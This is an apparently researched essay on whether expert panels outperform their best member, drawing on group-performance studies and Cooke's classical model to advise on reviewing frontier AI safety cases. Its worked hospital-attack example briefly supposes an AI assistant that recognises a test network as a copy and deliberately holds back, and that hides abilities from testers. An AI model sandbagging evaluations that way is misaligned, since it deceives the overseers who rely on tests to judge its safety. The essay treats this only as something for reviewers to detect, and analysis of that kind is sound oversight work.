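# Do expert panels outperform their best member on technically novel judgments? The evidence, and how to review frontier AI safety cases

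## What a panel is measured against, and what a safety case review has to judge

An organisation with a hard technical question can put it to several experts or to the one expert it trusts most. Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century. The comparison now matters for artificial intelligence because a company may write an argument that a highly capable general-purpose AI system (a "frontier" system) is safe to release, and somebody has to review that argument before the release. If six qualified people could review it, should the decision follow the group's judgment or that of its ablest member?

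### Baselines

A panel is a group of people responsible for a single judgment, whether or not they talk to each other. Whether a panel does well depends on whom it is compared with. The easiest comparison is with its average member, whose score is what one would get on average by picking members at random. A much harder comparison is with the best member after the fact, meaning whoever scored highest once the answers are known. The best member beforehand is the person one would have picked using only what was available before the judgment, such as a track record, a test or a reputation. A manager can hire the best member beforehand but not the best member after the fact, who can be identified only once the answers are in.

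Researchers often draw these comparison people from a nominal group, meaning people who worked alone and were grouped only on paper afterwards. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*. Three people bring three times the labour of one, and are more likely to include somebody who does well, even if they never speak to each other. Comparing a group with one lone worker would therefore credit the conversation with gains that come from having more people. Kämmer, Gaissmaier and Czienskowski (2013), in *The environment matters*, list another possible benchmark, the pooled response, such as the average of everyone's separate estimates.

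A group has a weak advantage if it does better than its average or randomly chosen member, and a strong advantage if it does better than the member who turns out to be best. The gap between the two is large. *The Task Space* (*Management Science*, 2026) had 1,231 people do 20 laboratory tasks, alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a random member of a matching nominal group on 19 of the 20 tasks, and in 93% of the combinations of task, difficulty and group size. They beat the best member on only 5 tasks, and in 26% of the combinations.

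Even the weak advantage may not appear. Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014), in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, had 146 students rank twelve items by their usefulness after a plane crash in the Canadian winter, first alone and then in 48 small groups. They scored each ranking by its distance from an expert's. On average, the groups did about as well as their average member (0.2 points worse) and 5.5 points worse than their best one. Group scores varied by about 7 points.

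Definitions vary slightly between papers, which can make a group look better or worse. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), a study of teams of AI models, counts a team that matches its best individual as having "strong synergy". Under the stricter definition above, the team must outperform that individual.

### Process loss

In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner gave the standard account of why groups so often fall short of their best member. In his equation, a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus its process loss. Potential productivity is what the members could produce if they combined their abilities perfectly, and process loss is the output lost through poor coordination or slack effort. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, use a later version of the equation that also includes process gains, since working together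 sometimes makes people perform better than they would alone.

A group's potential performance depends on the task. When people pull a rope, it is the sum of what each can pull. When climbers are tied together, it is the speed of the slowest. When a group must choose one answer, it is the performance of the best member, because one person with the right answer would be enough. If each person has an independent 50% chance of solving a problem, the potential is 50% for one person, 75% for two and 87.5% for three, and adding a twentieth person raises it by almost nothing.

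For tasks where the group must settle on one answer, then, a group that combined its members' work perfectly would only match its best member, and any mistake in combining that work would make it do worse. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment by Torrance with US Air Force crews made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. When the pilot had the right answer before the discussion, the crew failed to adopt it about one time in ten, compared with about one time in three when the gunner had it. The gunner's lower rank seems to be why crews missed his correct answers more often.

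### The luck of the best member

However, part of the gap arises because the member who turns out to be best was partly lucky, not because of how the group behaved. The size of this effect can be calculated.

If five equally skilled reviewers each answer 20 yes-or-no questions alone, with a 70% chance of being right on each question and independent errors, each can expect 14 right answers. The expected top score is higher. If F(k) is the probability that one reviewer gets k or fewer right, the probability that all five do is F(k)⁵, so the expected top score is the sum of 1 − F(k)⁵ over every k from 0 to 19. This is about 16.3 right answers, or 82%. The top scorer therefore looks twelve percentage points better than the 70% each reviewer could expect, despite having no more skill than the others.

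Now suppose the same five people discuss the questions as a panel and get 15 right, or 75%. In about three tests out of four, at least one of the five will have scored 16 or more alone, so the panel does worse than its best member, identified after the fact, and a researcher records a process loss. But the expected score for that top scorer on the next 20 questions is only 14. If the panel's accuracy stays at 75%, its expected score is 15, so it was the better choice to rely on beforehand, even though its best member beat it on the first test.

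The top scorer's apparent advantage shrinks on longer tests. Over 200 questions, the best score among the same five equally skilled people would be about 74%, only four points above their true accuracy. But reviewers of new technology rarely answer even 20 questions with known answers.

The same thing happens with probability forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who gives a 20% chance of harm scores 0.2² = 0.04 if no harm follows and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does.

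MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculated how slowly such scores separate skill from luck. If one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, each close to 50%, and another is always ten percentage points off, the worse forecaster still comes out ahead 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400.

With many contestants the effect can become strange. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 forecasters and 100 questions, where the forecasters' typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often somewhere around the hundredth most accurate, and the most accurate forecasters never won. They all gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score, while among the many who were moderately wrong, a few happened to be wrong in the direction that events then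 took. This is an extreme case. When Aldous made even the best forecasters inaccurate by ten points or more, the better ones did win more often, and the model assumes that people err independently, which Aldous himself calls unrealistic for people who look at the same evidence. (Tournaments often report Brier scores at twice the size given above, as Aldous notes, so it is worth checking the scale before comparing published figures.)

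*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the real example of an economist who was the most accurate of a newspaper's panel of roughly 50 in the second half of 2005. In the next half-year, the same economist's forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. One economist is weak evidence, but a reader who then followed the winner would have done worse than one who followed a typical member of the panel.

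Still, a group does not always beat the member identified beforehand as the best. Almaatouq and colleagues tested this by first scoring 1,200 people on how well they assigned imaginary students to dormitory rooms under various constraints. Later, they gave similar problems to groups of three and compared each group with three people who worked alone, one of whom they had marked as the best from the earlier scores. The groups found better solutions than a random person but slightly worse ones than the person with the best earlier score, by somewhere between almost nothing and 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers could identify that person because they had an earlier test on the same kind of problem, with a known maximum score.

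### Technically novel judgments

A technically novel judgment lacks such a test. It is a specialist judgment with no close precedent, few qualified judges, and late or no feedback on who was right. An engineer who approves an ordinary road bridge also makes a specialist judgment, but thousands of similar bridges exist and their failures are on record. A weather forecaster faces conditions that have never occurred in exactly the same form, but learns the next day whether the forecast was right. Someone who must judge whether a new AI system could hide its abilities from its testers has no such record to consult and may learn late, or never, whether the judgment was right.

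Each part of the definition removes something decision-makers normally use. Without precedents, there is no base rate to start from. With few qualified judges, the panel will be small, and its members may well have trained in the same places and read the same papers. Without feedback, nobody builds a track record, so it is hard to tell in advance who the best member is, and this may remain unknown even afterward.

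Some questions within a single review are also more novel than others. Many people are competent to judge whether a developer calculated an error margin correctly, because that question is old even if the system under test is the first of its kind.

This limits what laboratory studies can settle. *The Task Space* warns that laboratory tasks are short, self-contained and need minimal training, which is seldom true of work inside organisations. Results from dormitory puzzles and survival rankings show how groups come to do worse or better than their best member, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for six specialists reviewing a new AI system.

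### What is in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out how the practice could carry over to frontier AI. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and the result goes to decision-makers such as a board or a regulator. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. The case needs an objective (what counts as safe enough), arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which the case holds).

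Suppose a company wants to sell access to an AI assistant that is good at programming, but worries that criminals will use it against hospitals.

- Top claim: with the assistant on sale to paying customers, the chance that it makes possible an attack that shuts down a hospital stays below 1 in 10,000 a year.
- Supporting claim: the assistant cannot carry out such an attack by itself. Evidence: it failed in all 40 attempts on a copy of a hospital's network.
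- Supporting claim: a filter stops customers who want help with parts of an attack. Evidence: testers sent 500 disguised requests, and the filter blocked 490.
- Defeater: the assistant had one hour for each of the 40 attempts, and a customer could leave it running for a week.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step, a claim or a piece of evidence in the case. This one casts doubt on what the company concluded from the 40 failures, not on the failures themselves. The company could answer it by repeating the attempts with a week for each, or by narrowing the scope of the case by cutting off every customer's session after an hour.

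### Fault finding and verdict

Reviewing this case involves two different jobs. The first is fault finding, the search for specific errors or gaps that other people can examine once someone has named them. The one-hour limit is one such fault. Another reviewer might notice that the filter let through 2% of the disguised requests, so a criminal who sent 50 of them would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one past it (if each request had the same independent chance). A colleague can check that calculation in a minute. How much a group gains from its members depends heavily on whether they can recognise a right answer when they hear it, and they often can when the answer is a well-described fault.

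The verdict is the overall judgment, either a probability of harm or a yes or no on release. Even after the reviewers have listed every fault they can find and the company has repaired what it could, the evidence does not settle whether the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1 in 10,000. A model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts still has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing 40 in a row, and nobody knows how many criminals will try, or how hard. Two careful reviewers could agree on every fact in the file and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of 100.

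In Steiner's equation, a panel's potential differs between finding faults and reaching a verdict. Members can combine the faults they find, so if one reviewer finds the time limit and another finds the weak filter, the panel has both, and its potential is higher than its best member's. For a verdict, the panel must settle on one answer. If it chooses among its members' answers, its potential is that of its best member, and it has to find out who that is. So for the six people described at the start, it may be sensible to use all of them to find faults but to give their judgments different weights in the verdict.

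The jobs also differ in what anyone can learn afterwards. An overlooked fault may show up in the next round of tests, but a verdict on a rare disaster gets almost no feedback, even in principle. In a sketch of a safety case for a current system, Buhl and colleagues set the line for unacceptable risk at a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If one reviewer puts the yearly chance of this at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10 million, and a year passes without harm, their Brier scores differ by only 0.0001. A reviewer who had said there was no risk would have scored better than both.

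## Does the question have an answer that can be checked?

On most of the tasks that psychologists have tested, a group does about as well as its second-best member. Hill (1982) reached this conclusion in *Group Versus Individual Performance*, a review of the experiments. These compared the group with one individual, the most competent of several people working separately, those people's pooled responses, or a mathematical model of what the group should achieve. Hill concentrated on experiments that assigned people at random, so that differences between people would not be mistaken for effects of working together. The results supported Steiner's idea of process loss, though there were also signs of process gain.

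A panel that only matches its second-best member may still have done well, because luck affects how members rank. Among the five equally skilled reviewers described earlier, who could each expect 14 right answers out of 20, the second-highest score averages about 15. A panel that matched it would average about a point more than any member could expect alone. If some members really are more skilled than others, falling short of the best member matters more.

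Gigone and Hastie (1997), in *Proper Analysis of the Accuracy of Group Judgments*, concluded that groups excel at judgments only under limited conditions. They complained that researchers had been slow to identify those conditions, partly because their methods were hard to compare and often substandard. Groups do better when their members can check an answer, one condition that has held up fairly well since then.

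### How many members need to be right

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents. If one member of a group works out that it costs five, that person can convince the others in seconds by showing that the bat then costs $1.05 and the two add up to $1.10. Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist who worked on such problems from the 1970s, used the term "truth wins" for this pattern, in which the group adopts the right answer once one member has it.

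If each member has a chance p of solving a problem alone, and the group adopts the right answer whenever any member finds it ("truth wins"), a group of r people solves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. The National Academies' *Enhancing Team Performance* gives this formula as a baseline and notes that groups in free discussion generally fall well below it. One reason is that groups usually accept a right answer only if at least two members have it ("truth-supported wins"), according to *Group Problem Solving*, a set of University of Oregon lecture notes. The exceptions are problems whose solution is obvious once someone points it out.

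For a group of five whose members err independently, the number who must be right makes a large difference to the group's chance of success:

| Members who must have the right answer | Hard question (each has a 30% chance) | Easier question (each has a 70% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| One (truth wins) | 83% | 99.8% |
| Two (truth-supported wins) | 47% | 97% |
| Three (majority vote) | 16% | 84% |

On the hard question, a majority vote is right less often than one member picked at random, who would be right 30% of the time. If one right member can convince the rest, the five are right far more often than any of them could expect to be alone. Novel technical questions may often be hard in this way, with most of the panel wrong at the start.

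### The dispute over classroom teams

In 1989, Michaelsen, Watson and Black reported that student teams had beaten their best members. The teams were used to working together, and they worked on material relevant to them for real rewards. The researchers claimed an "assembly bonus effect", meaning that a group does better than any of its members and any combination of their separate efforts.

Tindale and Larson (1992) replied in *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* that this was highly unlikely. They ran computer simulations based on the original findings, added data from similar circumstances, and concluded that the classroom teams had performed much like ordinary laboratory groups.

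A test with many questions shows how a team can beat its best member without any assembly bonus. The best member has the highest total but doesn't know every answer, and the team can take each answer from whoever has it. If five students each have a 70% chance on each of 20 questions, the best of their totals averages 16.3. A majority vote on every question, with no discussion at all, averages 16.7. A team that adopts every right answer that at least two members have averages 19.4. It easily beats its best member, yet it has added nothing to what its members knew when they walked in. (Students who share a textbook also share some mistakes, so a real team would gain less.)

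Michaelsen and colleagues replied that the critics had applied the simulations incorrectly, relied on very limited new data, and overrated laboratory groups. Tindale and Larson stood by their position. In a related study by Watson, Michaelsen and Sharp (1991), groups worked together for more than 30 hours with course grades at stake. The results overwhelmingly favoured the groups throughout, at least for "this type of task".

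Someone choosing between a panel and its best member may not mind which side was right, since the teams scored higher either way, but it does matter for how the panel works. If the gain comes from taking each answer from whoever has it, the members must be able to tell who that is on each question.

### What makes an answer checkable

In 1986, Laughlin and his colleague Alan Ellis set out four conditions for a checkable answer, which they called "demonstrable":

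1. The members agree on a system for working the problem out, such as arithmetic.
2. The problem contains enough information to reach a solution within that system.
3. Members who could not find the solution can recognise it when somebody explains it.
4. The member who has the solution has the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

The bat and ball problem meets all four conditions. The last two conditions depend on the people as much as on the problem, so the same answer can be checkable for one panel and not for another. In the University of Kansas's *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), Nate Meikle, who studies teams in organisations, said that a member may want the right answer, but "I also might want to please my boss". The Air Force crews that passed over their gunner's right answers may have had a similar problem. Meikle's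 own paper concludes that groups make better decisions the more their members can show that their proposals are correct and recognise when others' are.

### Groups that beat their best member

Laughlin later found a task on which groups reliably had a strong advantage. Each of the letters A to J stands for a different digit from 0 to 9, and the solver must work out the code in as few trials as possible. In each trial, the solver proposes a sum in letters, receives the answer in letters, makes a guess about the code, and learns whether the guess is right.

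Suppose A is 3, B is 7, C is 0 and E is 1. A solver who asks for A + B gets EC, meaning 10. Two different digits can't add up to more than 17, so the first letter of a two-letter answer must be 1, and the solver knows that E is 1. Adding all ten letters is a better first move. The digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45 whatever the code is, so if the answer is GD, then G is 4 and D is 5. Many people wouldn't think of this, but anyone who can add will accept it when they hear it.

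Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems*, gave two such problems to individuals and to groups of two to five. Groups of three, four and five proposed more complex equations and needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Scientific American reported that pairs did only about as well as two people working separately.

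This comparison is demanding because, with only two problems to solve, the best individual was probably lucky as well as able. The groups could still do better because the problem takes several steps, and different members can contribute different ones. One person can suggest the first equation, another the second, and a third can point out a false deduction before the group uses a trial on it. Laughlin gave much the same explanation in ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*, saying that people working together come up with correct responses and adopt them, reject wrong ones, and process information effectively.

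In this task, participants learn immediately whether each hypothesis is right or wrong. The researchers did not assume the result would carry over to other problems, and The Psychologist quoted their call for further research on whether three people are enough elsewhere.

### Rejecting errors is easier than recognising the truth

Often the evidence rules out some answers without identifying the right one. Suppose a hidden rule divides playing cards into two sets. The eight of diamonds and the four of hearts fit the rule, and the jack of clubs does not. Anyone can show that the rule is not "black cards". But it could be "red cards", "even numbers" or "cards below ten", and a member who favours one of these cannot prove it to the rest of the panel without more cards.

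*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with sets of four people working separately on problems of this sort. The groups did as well as the best of the four individuals at avoiding proposing rules that the evidence had already excluded, but only as well as the second best at finding the correct rule.

More information helped the groups and the two best individuals, but not the third and fourth best. It also led to more disagreement within the groups. Members then voted less, took turns more, and more often settled on a rule that none of them had proposed beforehand. Very few of these new rules were correct.

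In a second experiment, Laughlin and colleagues allowed more time and used different materials, and the groups matched the best individual on both measures. The groups may have needed the extra time, but the change in materials makes it hard to be sure.

### Comparing twenty tasks

Most experiments on groups use a single task, and the choice of task can decide the result. A researcher who used only anagrams would conclude that groups beat their best member, while one who used only a reaction game would conclude that they don't. *The Task Space* addressed this by running 20 tasks under the same conditions.

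The researchers first collected 102 tasks from published studies and described each by 24 features. They asked, for example, whether the task has an objectively correct solution, whether people would recognise that solution once somebody explained it, and whether members can usefully split up the work. Several of the questions come from Laughlin and Ellis's conditions. A panel of 121 online workers rated the tasks on 23 of the features, and the researchers rated the other one themselves.

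They then chose 20 varied tasks and made easy, medium and hard versions of each. In a word-building task, for instance, the harder versions allowed fewer valid words. Of the 1,231 participants, 193 worked alone and the rest worked in 134 groups of three and 106 groups of six. Each person or group received five tasks, with a practice round before each.

To build the baseline, the researchers took people who had done the same version of the same task alone and randomly assigned them to nominal groups of three or six, which existed only on paper. They compared each real group's score with the best score in a nominal group of the same size, and with the score of a random member. A real group of six had to beat the best of six people, which is harder than beating the best of three. The best score in a nominal group partly reflects luck, so this comparison slightly disadvantages the real groups.

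Groups nearly always beat a random member but beat the best one in only 26% of the combinations. Results varied widely, from groups doing three times worse than the best individual to groups doing 60% better. Groups did very well at unscrambling words and poorly at a moral reasoning task. At typing and at assigning students to rooms, they beat a random member but not the best one.

Groups beat their best member when the task was to form as many words as they could, but not when it was to write advertisements. Both tasks call for creative thinking, and an older classification puts them in the same category. But anyone can check whether a string of letters is an English word, while it is hard to tell which advertisement will attract more clicks. The researchers suggest that groups got caught up in discussing whether an advertisement was appealing.

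The researchers fitted a statistical model to 15 of the tasks and used it to predict the results on the other five. They then scrambled the task features one at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Whether the task had a demonstrably correct answer was the most useful feature for predicting both kinds of advantage. It accounted for about 20% of the model's error for strong advantage and about 15% for weak advantage. Creativity came second, with just over 10%. Groups also gained more on tasks they could divide up, and less on tasks where people could not be sure their approach would lead to the desired result.

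*The Task Space* compared groups on creative tasks with the best single list of ideas. Older experiments, which found that people working separately produced more ideas than groups, merged everyone's separate lists and removed the duplicates, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. When participants in *The Task Space* had to think of ways to sort foods into categories, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three people working separately, each as productive as that individual, would together have produced three times as many, less any duplicates. Similarly, a review panel may find more faults than its best member but fewer than its members would have found between them working separately.

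When predicting strong advantage on new tasks, the model had a typical error of 0.28, on a scale where 1 means that the group equalled its best member. That is clearly better than the 0.37 of a model based on older task categories, which did no better than ignoring the task altogether. But the error is still large enough that a group predicted to do 10% better than its best member could easily do 18% worse or 38% better.

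The researchers also did not vary the features directly. Forming words differs from writing advertisements in several ways, so the experiment shows that checkable answers are associated with group success, but not that they cause it. The participants were also members of the public, not experts. A panel of specialists could do worse relative to its best member than these groups did, because that member may know far more than the others, or because the others may not understand that member's reasons.

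### Complexity is a poor guide

In the dormitory-room experiment, Almaatouq and colleagues varied the problem's complexity by changing the number of students, rooms and constraints. On complex versions, but not simple ones, groups of three were as fast as the fastest of three people working separately and more efficient than the most efficient of them.

Efficiency here combines speed with quality. According to a summary by Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, the groups' solutions got worse as tasks became more complex, but their gain in speed more than made up for it. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that on a complex task teams could do "almost as well as the very best individual", but much faster. A slightly worse answer that arrives sooner is usually a bad trade when judging whether a dangerous system is safe.

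*Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. The experiment used the same kind of room problem, but the groups talked over a live online connection instead of sending chat messages. Working together improved scores on simple problems (six students, four rooms and two constraints) and lowered them on complex ones (eight students, six rooms and eight constraints). The researchers planned for 152 participants but ended up with 85. Each group condition had only 21 people, in seven groups of three, so a couple of unusually good or bad groups could have changed the result.

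*The Task Space* gives a reason not to expect a general rule. As complexity rose, groups' advantage over a random member grew on the room problem but shrank on a version of Whac-a-Mole, where players hit targets as they pop up. A manager who knows only that a review will be complicated therefore can't tell whether a panel would beat its best member.

### What reviewers can check in a novel judgment

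None of these experiments involved people reviewing a new technology, so applying their results to technically novel judgments is an inference. We can still use the four conditions to ask, for each part of a review, whether one reviewer who is right could convince the others.

In the safety case for the AI assistant that criminals might use against hospitals, one reviewer might point out that each of the 40 attempts on the copied hospital network stopped after an hour, although a customer could run the assistant for a week. The other reviewers can look up both figures. They can also redo the arithmetic on the disguised requests that get past the filter. These faults meet all four conditions, so one member finding them should be enough. Reviewers can reject a mistaken objection in the same way, for instance if the test records show that the assistant did have a week.

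Some faults are harder to show to colleagues from other fields. A specialist in language models might argue that the assistant noticed the network was a copy and held back. A colleague who knows hospital networks may be unable to judge this argument, so the third condition fails. The panel would then be closer to "truth-supported wins", where the specialist needs a second person who can confirm the point. A panel with one expert from each field lacks that second person. A second expert in the most important field might be worth more than an expert from an additional field.

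The rule-induction results apply to the question of why the assistant failed all 40 times. It may have lacked the skill, run out of time or held back on purpose. If the records show that it gave up after ten minutes in every attempt, the panel can rule out a lack of time. But the records may fit both of the other explanations, and discussion won't prove which is right. Like the card players who need to see more cards, the reviewers need new evidence, so they would do better to ask for a test on which the two explanations predict different results.

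The panel also can't check that it has found every fault. A reviewer can point to a fault, but even after a long list of them has been repaired, there may be another that no member thought of.

The overall estimate of risk is usually the hardest part to check. Reviewers may not agree on how to turn test results into a yearly probability, which breaks the first condition, and for a new system they rarely have enough information to determine that probability, which breaks the second. A member who happened to have the right figure could not prove it, so the panel would have to vote, average or defer to somebody. Each of these can work reasonably well or badly for reasons that have little to do with "truth wins".

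Reviewers can still check some parts of the estimate. If the company assumed that the filter misses 0.2% of disguised requests, but it missed 2% in the company's own tests, any reviewer can show that this part of the estimate is ten times too low. The estimate also depends on how many criminals will try. If one reviewer expects 50 and another expects 5,000, neither can prove their number to the other, and the difference may change the final figure by a factor of up to 100.

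## Can the best reviewer be identified beforehand?

When reviewers disagree about something none of them can prove, such as how many criminals will misuse an AI assistant, the organisation could follow the best judge among them. To do that, it has to identify that person before the answer is known.

Picking the wrong reviewer can lower accuracy, compared with a majority vote, far more than picking the right one raises it. Suppose one of five reviewers answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the other four answer 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of all five is right 89% of the time. Following the best reviewer instead raises accuracy by one percentage point, while following any of the others lowers it by 19. The organisation would have to be about 95% sure of its pick for following one person to be more accurate than the vote.

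It could instead give that person extra votes. If errors are independent, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 for the best reviewer and 0.85 for each of the others. The panel then follows the best reviewer unless all four of the others disagree, and it is right 92% of the time. If the extra weight goes to one of the weaker reviewers by mistake, the panel is still right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for that reviewer alone.

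Weighting experts' votes can be useful even when the weights are based on imperfect impressions of their competence. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) examined panels that weighted each expert's vote based on other people's ratings of that expert's competence. These panels were less accurate than panels with ideal weights, but in many cases they came close.

### Colleagues' opinions and self-confidence

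Group members often have some idea which of them are good at a task. Yetton and Bottger (1982), in *Individual versus Group Problem Solving*, tested a strategy in which the group picks the member it thinks is best and adopts that person's answer. This did about as well as letting the group discuss the problem. It could save an organisation time, but matching discussion is a low bar, because a group that discusses a problem usually does worse than the member who turns out to have been best.

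In *The Effects of Member Expertise on Group Decision-Making and Performance*, Bonner, Baumann and Dalal (2002) told some groups who their strongest member was. Those groups gave that member's proposals more weight. If an organisation has real evidence about who is best, it is probably worth sharing with the panel. Without such evidence, people may defer to rank, as the Air Force crews seem to have done.

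Meslec and colleagues tested whether groups do better when they try to identify their best member. In their plane-crash exercise, some groups had to agree on the rank of every item, while others had to find their most capable member and try to improve that person's answer. Half the groups were told their rule directly. The rest worked it out from a story, either about ants that strengthen the trail of whichever ant has found food or about bees that choose a nest together. Groups that looked for their best member fell 4.9 points short of that member's score, compared with 6.2 points for groups that had to agree, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

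In a second experiment, 333 Dutch students in 79 groups ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon:

| What the group did | Average score relative to its best member |
|---|---|
| Read the ant story and made a rule from it | +3.1 |
| Had to agree on every item | +1.4 |
| Made its own rule, with the aim of beating its best member | −1.4 |
| Received no guidance | −2.5 |

The ant groups did significantly better than both kinds of group that chose their own method, but not significantly better than the groups that had to agree. Scores varied by nine or ten points within each condition, and the overall difference among the four conditions fell just short of the usual standard for significance. In the second experiment, no group was told directly to find its best member, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that rule from the effect of the story. Neither experiment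 shows how often groups picked the right person.

An organisation that can't tell which reviewer is best might do better to train them all. In *Improving Group Performance by Training in Individual Problem Solving*, Bottger and Yetton trained people individually before they worked in groups on the same Moon problem. Across 80 groups of managers and business students, the training raised both individual ability and group performance by 0.6 standard deviations.

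Self-rated confidence is another possible cue for picking the best reviewer, but it may mean different things on different questions. One way to test it is to ask people for ranges that they think have an 80% chance of containing the answer, then count how often they do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports this count for a survey of 421 people, about a third of whom gave usable ranges. The result fell inside 87% of the ranges for a test of AI programming ability, but only 58% of those for AI companies' revenue. The respondents were therefore slightly too cautious about the programming test and far too sure about the revenue.

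### Scoring experts on seed questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke built a whole method around checking experts' confidence in this way. He published it in 1991, and it is now known as the classical model. Its applications, as Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes, include volcanic hazards, disease from contaminated food, and the contribution of ice sheets to sea-level rise. It works as follows:

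1. **Seed questions.** The organisers prepare questions from the experts' field to which they know the answers and the experts don't. A reviewer of AI systems might have to estimate how many of 500 disguised requests got past an earlier assistant's filter. For each question, the expert gives three numbers, which the true value should fall below with a probability of 5%, 50% and 95%.

2. **Calibration score.** The three numbers create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. With N questions, the mismatch between the actual shares s and these expected shares p is 2N × Σ s ln(s/p). The calibration score is roughly the probability that an expert whose percentages were exactly right would show at least this much mismatch by chance (from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). A score of 1 means a perfect match.

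3. **Information score.** An expert could achieve good calibration with ranges so wide that they are useless. For each question, the organisers therefore take the interval that contains everyone's numbers and the true value, and extend it by 10% at each end. If r is the share of this interval that each of the expert's bins covers, the information score is Σ p ln(p/r), averaged over all the questions. When the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who answers 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76.

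4. **Weights.** The organisers multiply the two scores, drop anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and scale the results to add up to 100%. The panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives this combined answer the highest score on the seed questions.

Suppose three reviewers answer 20 seed questions, so the four bins should contain about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values. The information scores here are invented, and the weights are those before any cut-off:

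| Reviewer | True values in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 40% |
| Sharper | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 59% |
| Overconfident | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.8 | 0.01 | 1% |

The overconfident reviewer's ranges should have missed about two true values but missed eight. That reviewer gets almost no weight, despite having six times the cautious reviewer's information score. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* explains that the information score is designed to change slowly, so that large differences in the width of experts' ranges make only a modest difference. Calibration scores can easily differ by a factor of 100 or more.

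Performance weighting can give a few people most of the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions and estimated the risk that various patients would die within 30 days. Only two had a calibration score above 0.05, and together they received 93% of the weight. Both were surgical residents, doctors still training in their specialty. The estimated risks ranged from 21% to 63% across the patients with equal weights, and from 12% to 51% with performance weights.

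An organisation that picked reviewers by seniority would have been very unlikely to choose those two residents first. They may have been the best judges or just lucky on the 14 questions.

### Do the weights work on other questions?

The scores do seem to reflect expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Louis Goossens in which teachers at a technical institution scored better than their students on technical questions.

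In 45 studies, Cooke and Goossens also compared weighting experts by performance, weighting them equally, and giving all the weight to the single best expert. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 studies and did best of the three in 27. In at least 17 of the other 18, the single best expert therefore did at least as well as the performance-weighted panel.

However, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning* points out, this comparison favoured the classical model. It used the same combined score to set the weights and to judge the results, and it used the same seed questions for both. Reusing the questions also overstates the single best expert's performance, because that expert's top score on them was partly luck.

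A fairer test sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the panels on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies. On the questions used to set the weights, performance-weighted panels outscored equally weighted ones in 32 of the 33 studies. When the weights were set on 80% of the questions and tested on the remaining 20%, they did so in 26, still far more than chance would produce. On those held-out questions, the performance-weighted panels had only about three-quarters of the equally weighted panels' calibration score, but they scored higher overall because their information score was about twice as high.

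The World Health Organization study *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* showed the same trade-off. It had 73 experts in 112 overlapping panels, each covering one hazard in one part of the world. Weighting experts by performance gave a better combined score than weighting them equally in 62% of the panels, but equal weighting had slightly better calibration.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the decision. In the combined score, doubling the information fully offsets halving the calibration score. Someone planning food inspections may well prefer a narrower estimate that is a little less reliable. For a safety case, a narrow range that leaves out the true risk could lead to the release of a dangerous system, while a wide range might only lead to more testing. On this evidence, I expect many safety reviewers would choose equal weights, unless some members' calibration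 is terrible.

Weighting experts equally protects a panel from relying on the wrong one, but it also gives people who badly misjudge their uncertainty as much weight as everyone else. Such people may be common. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

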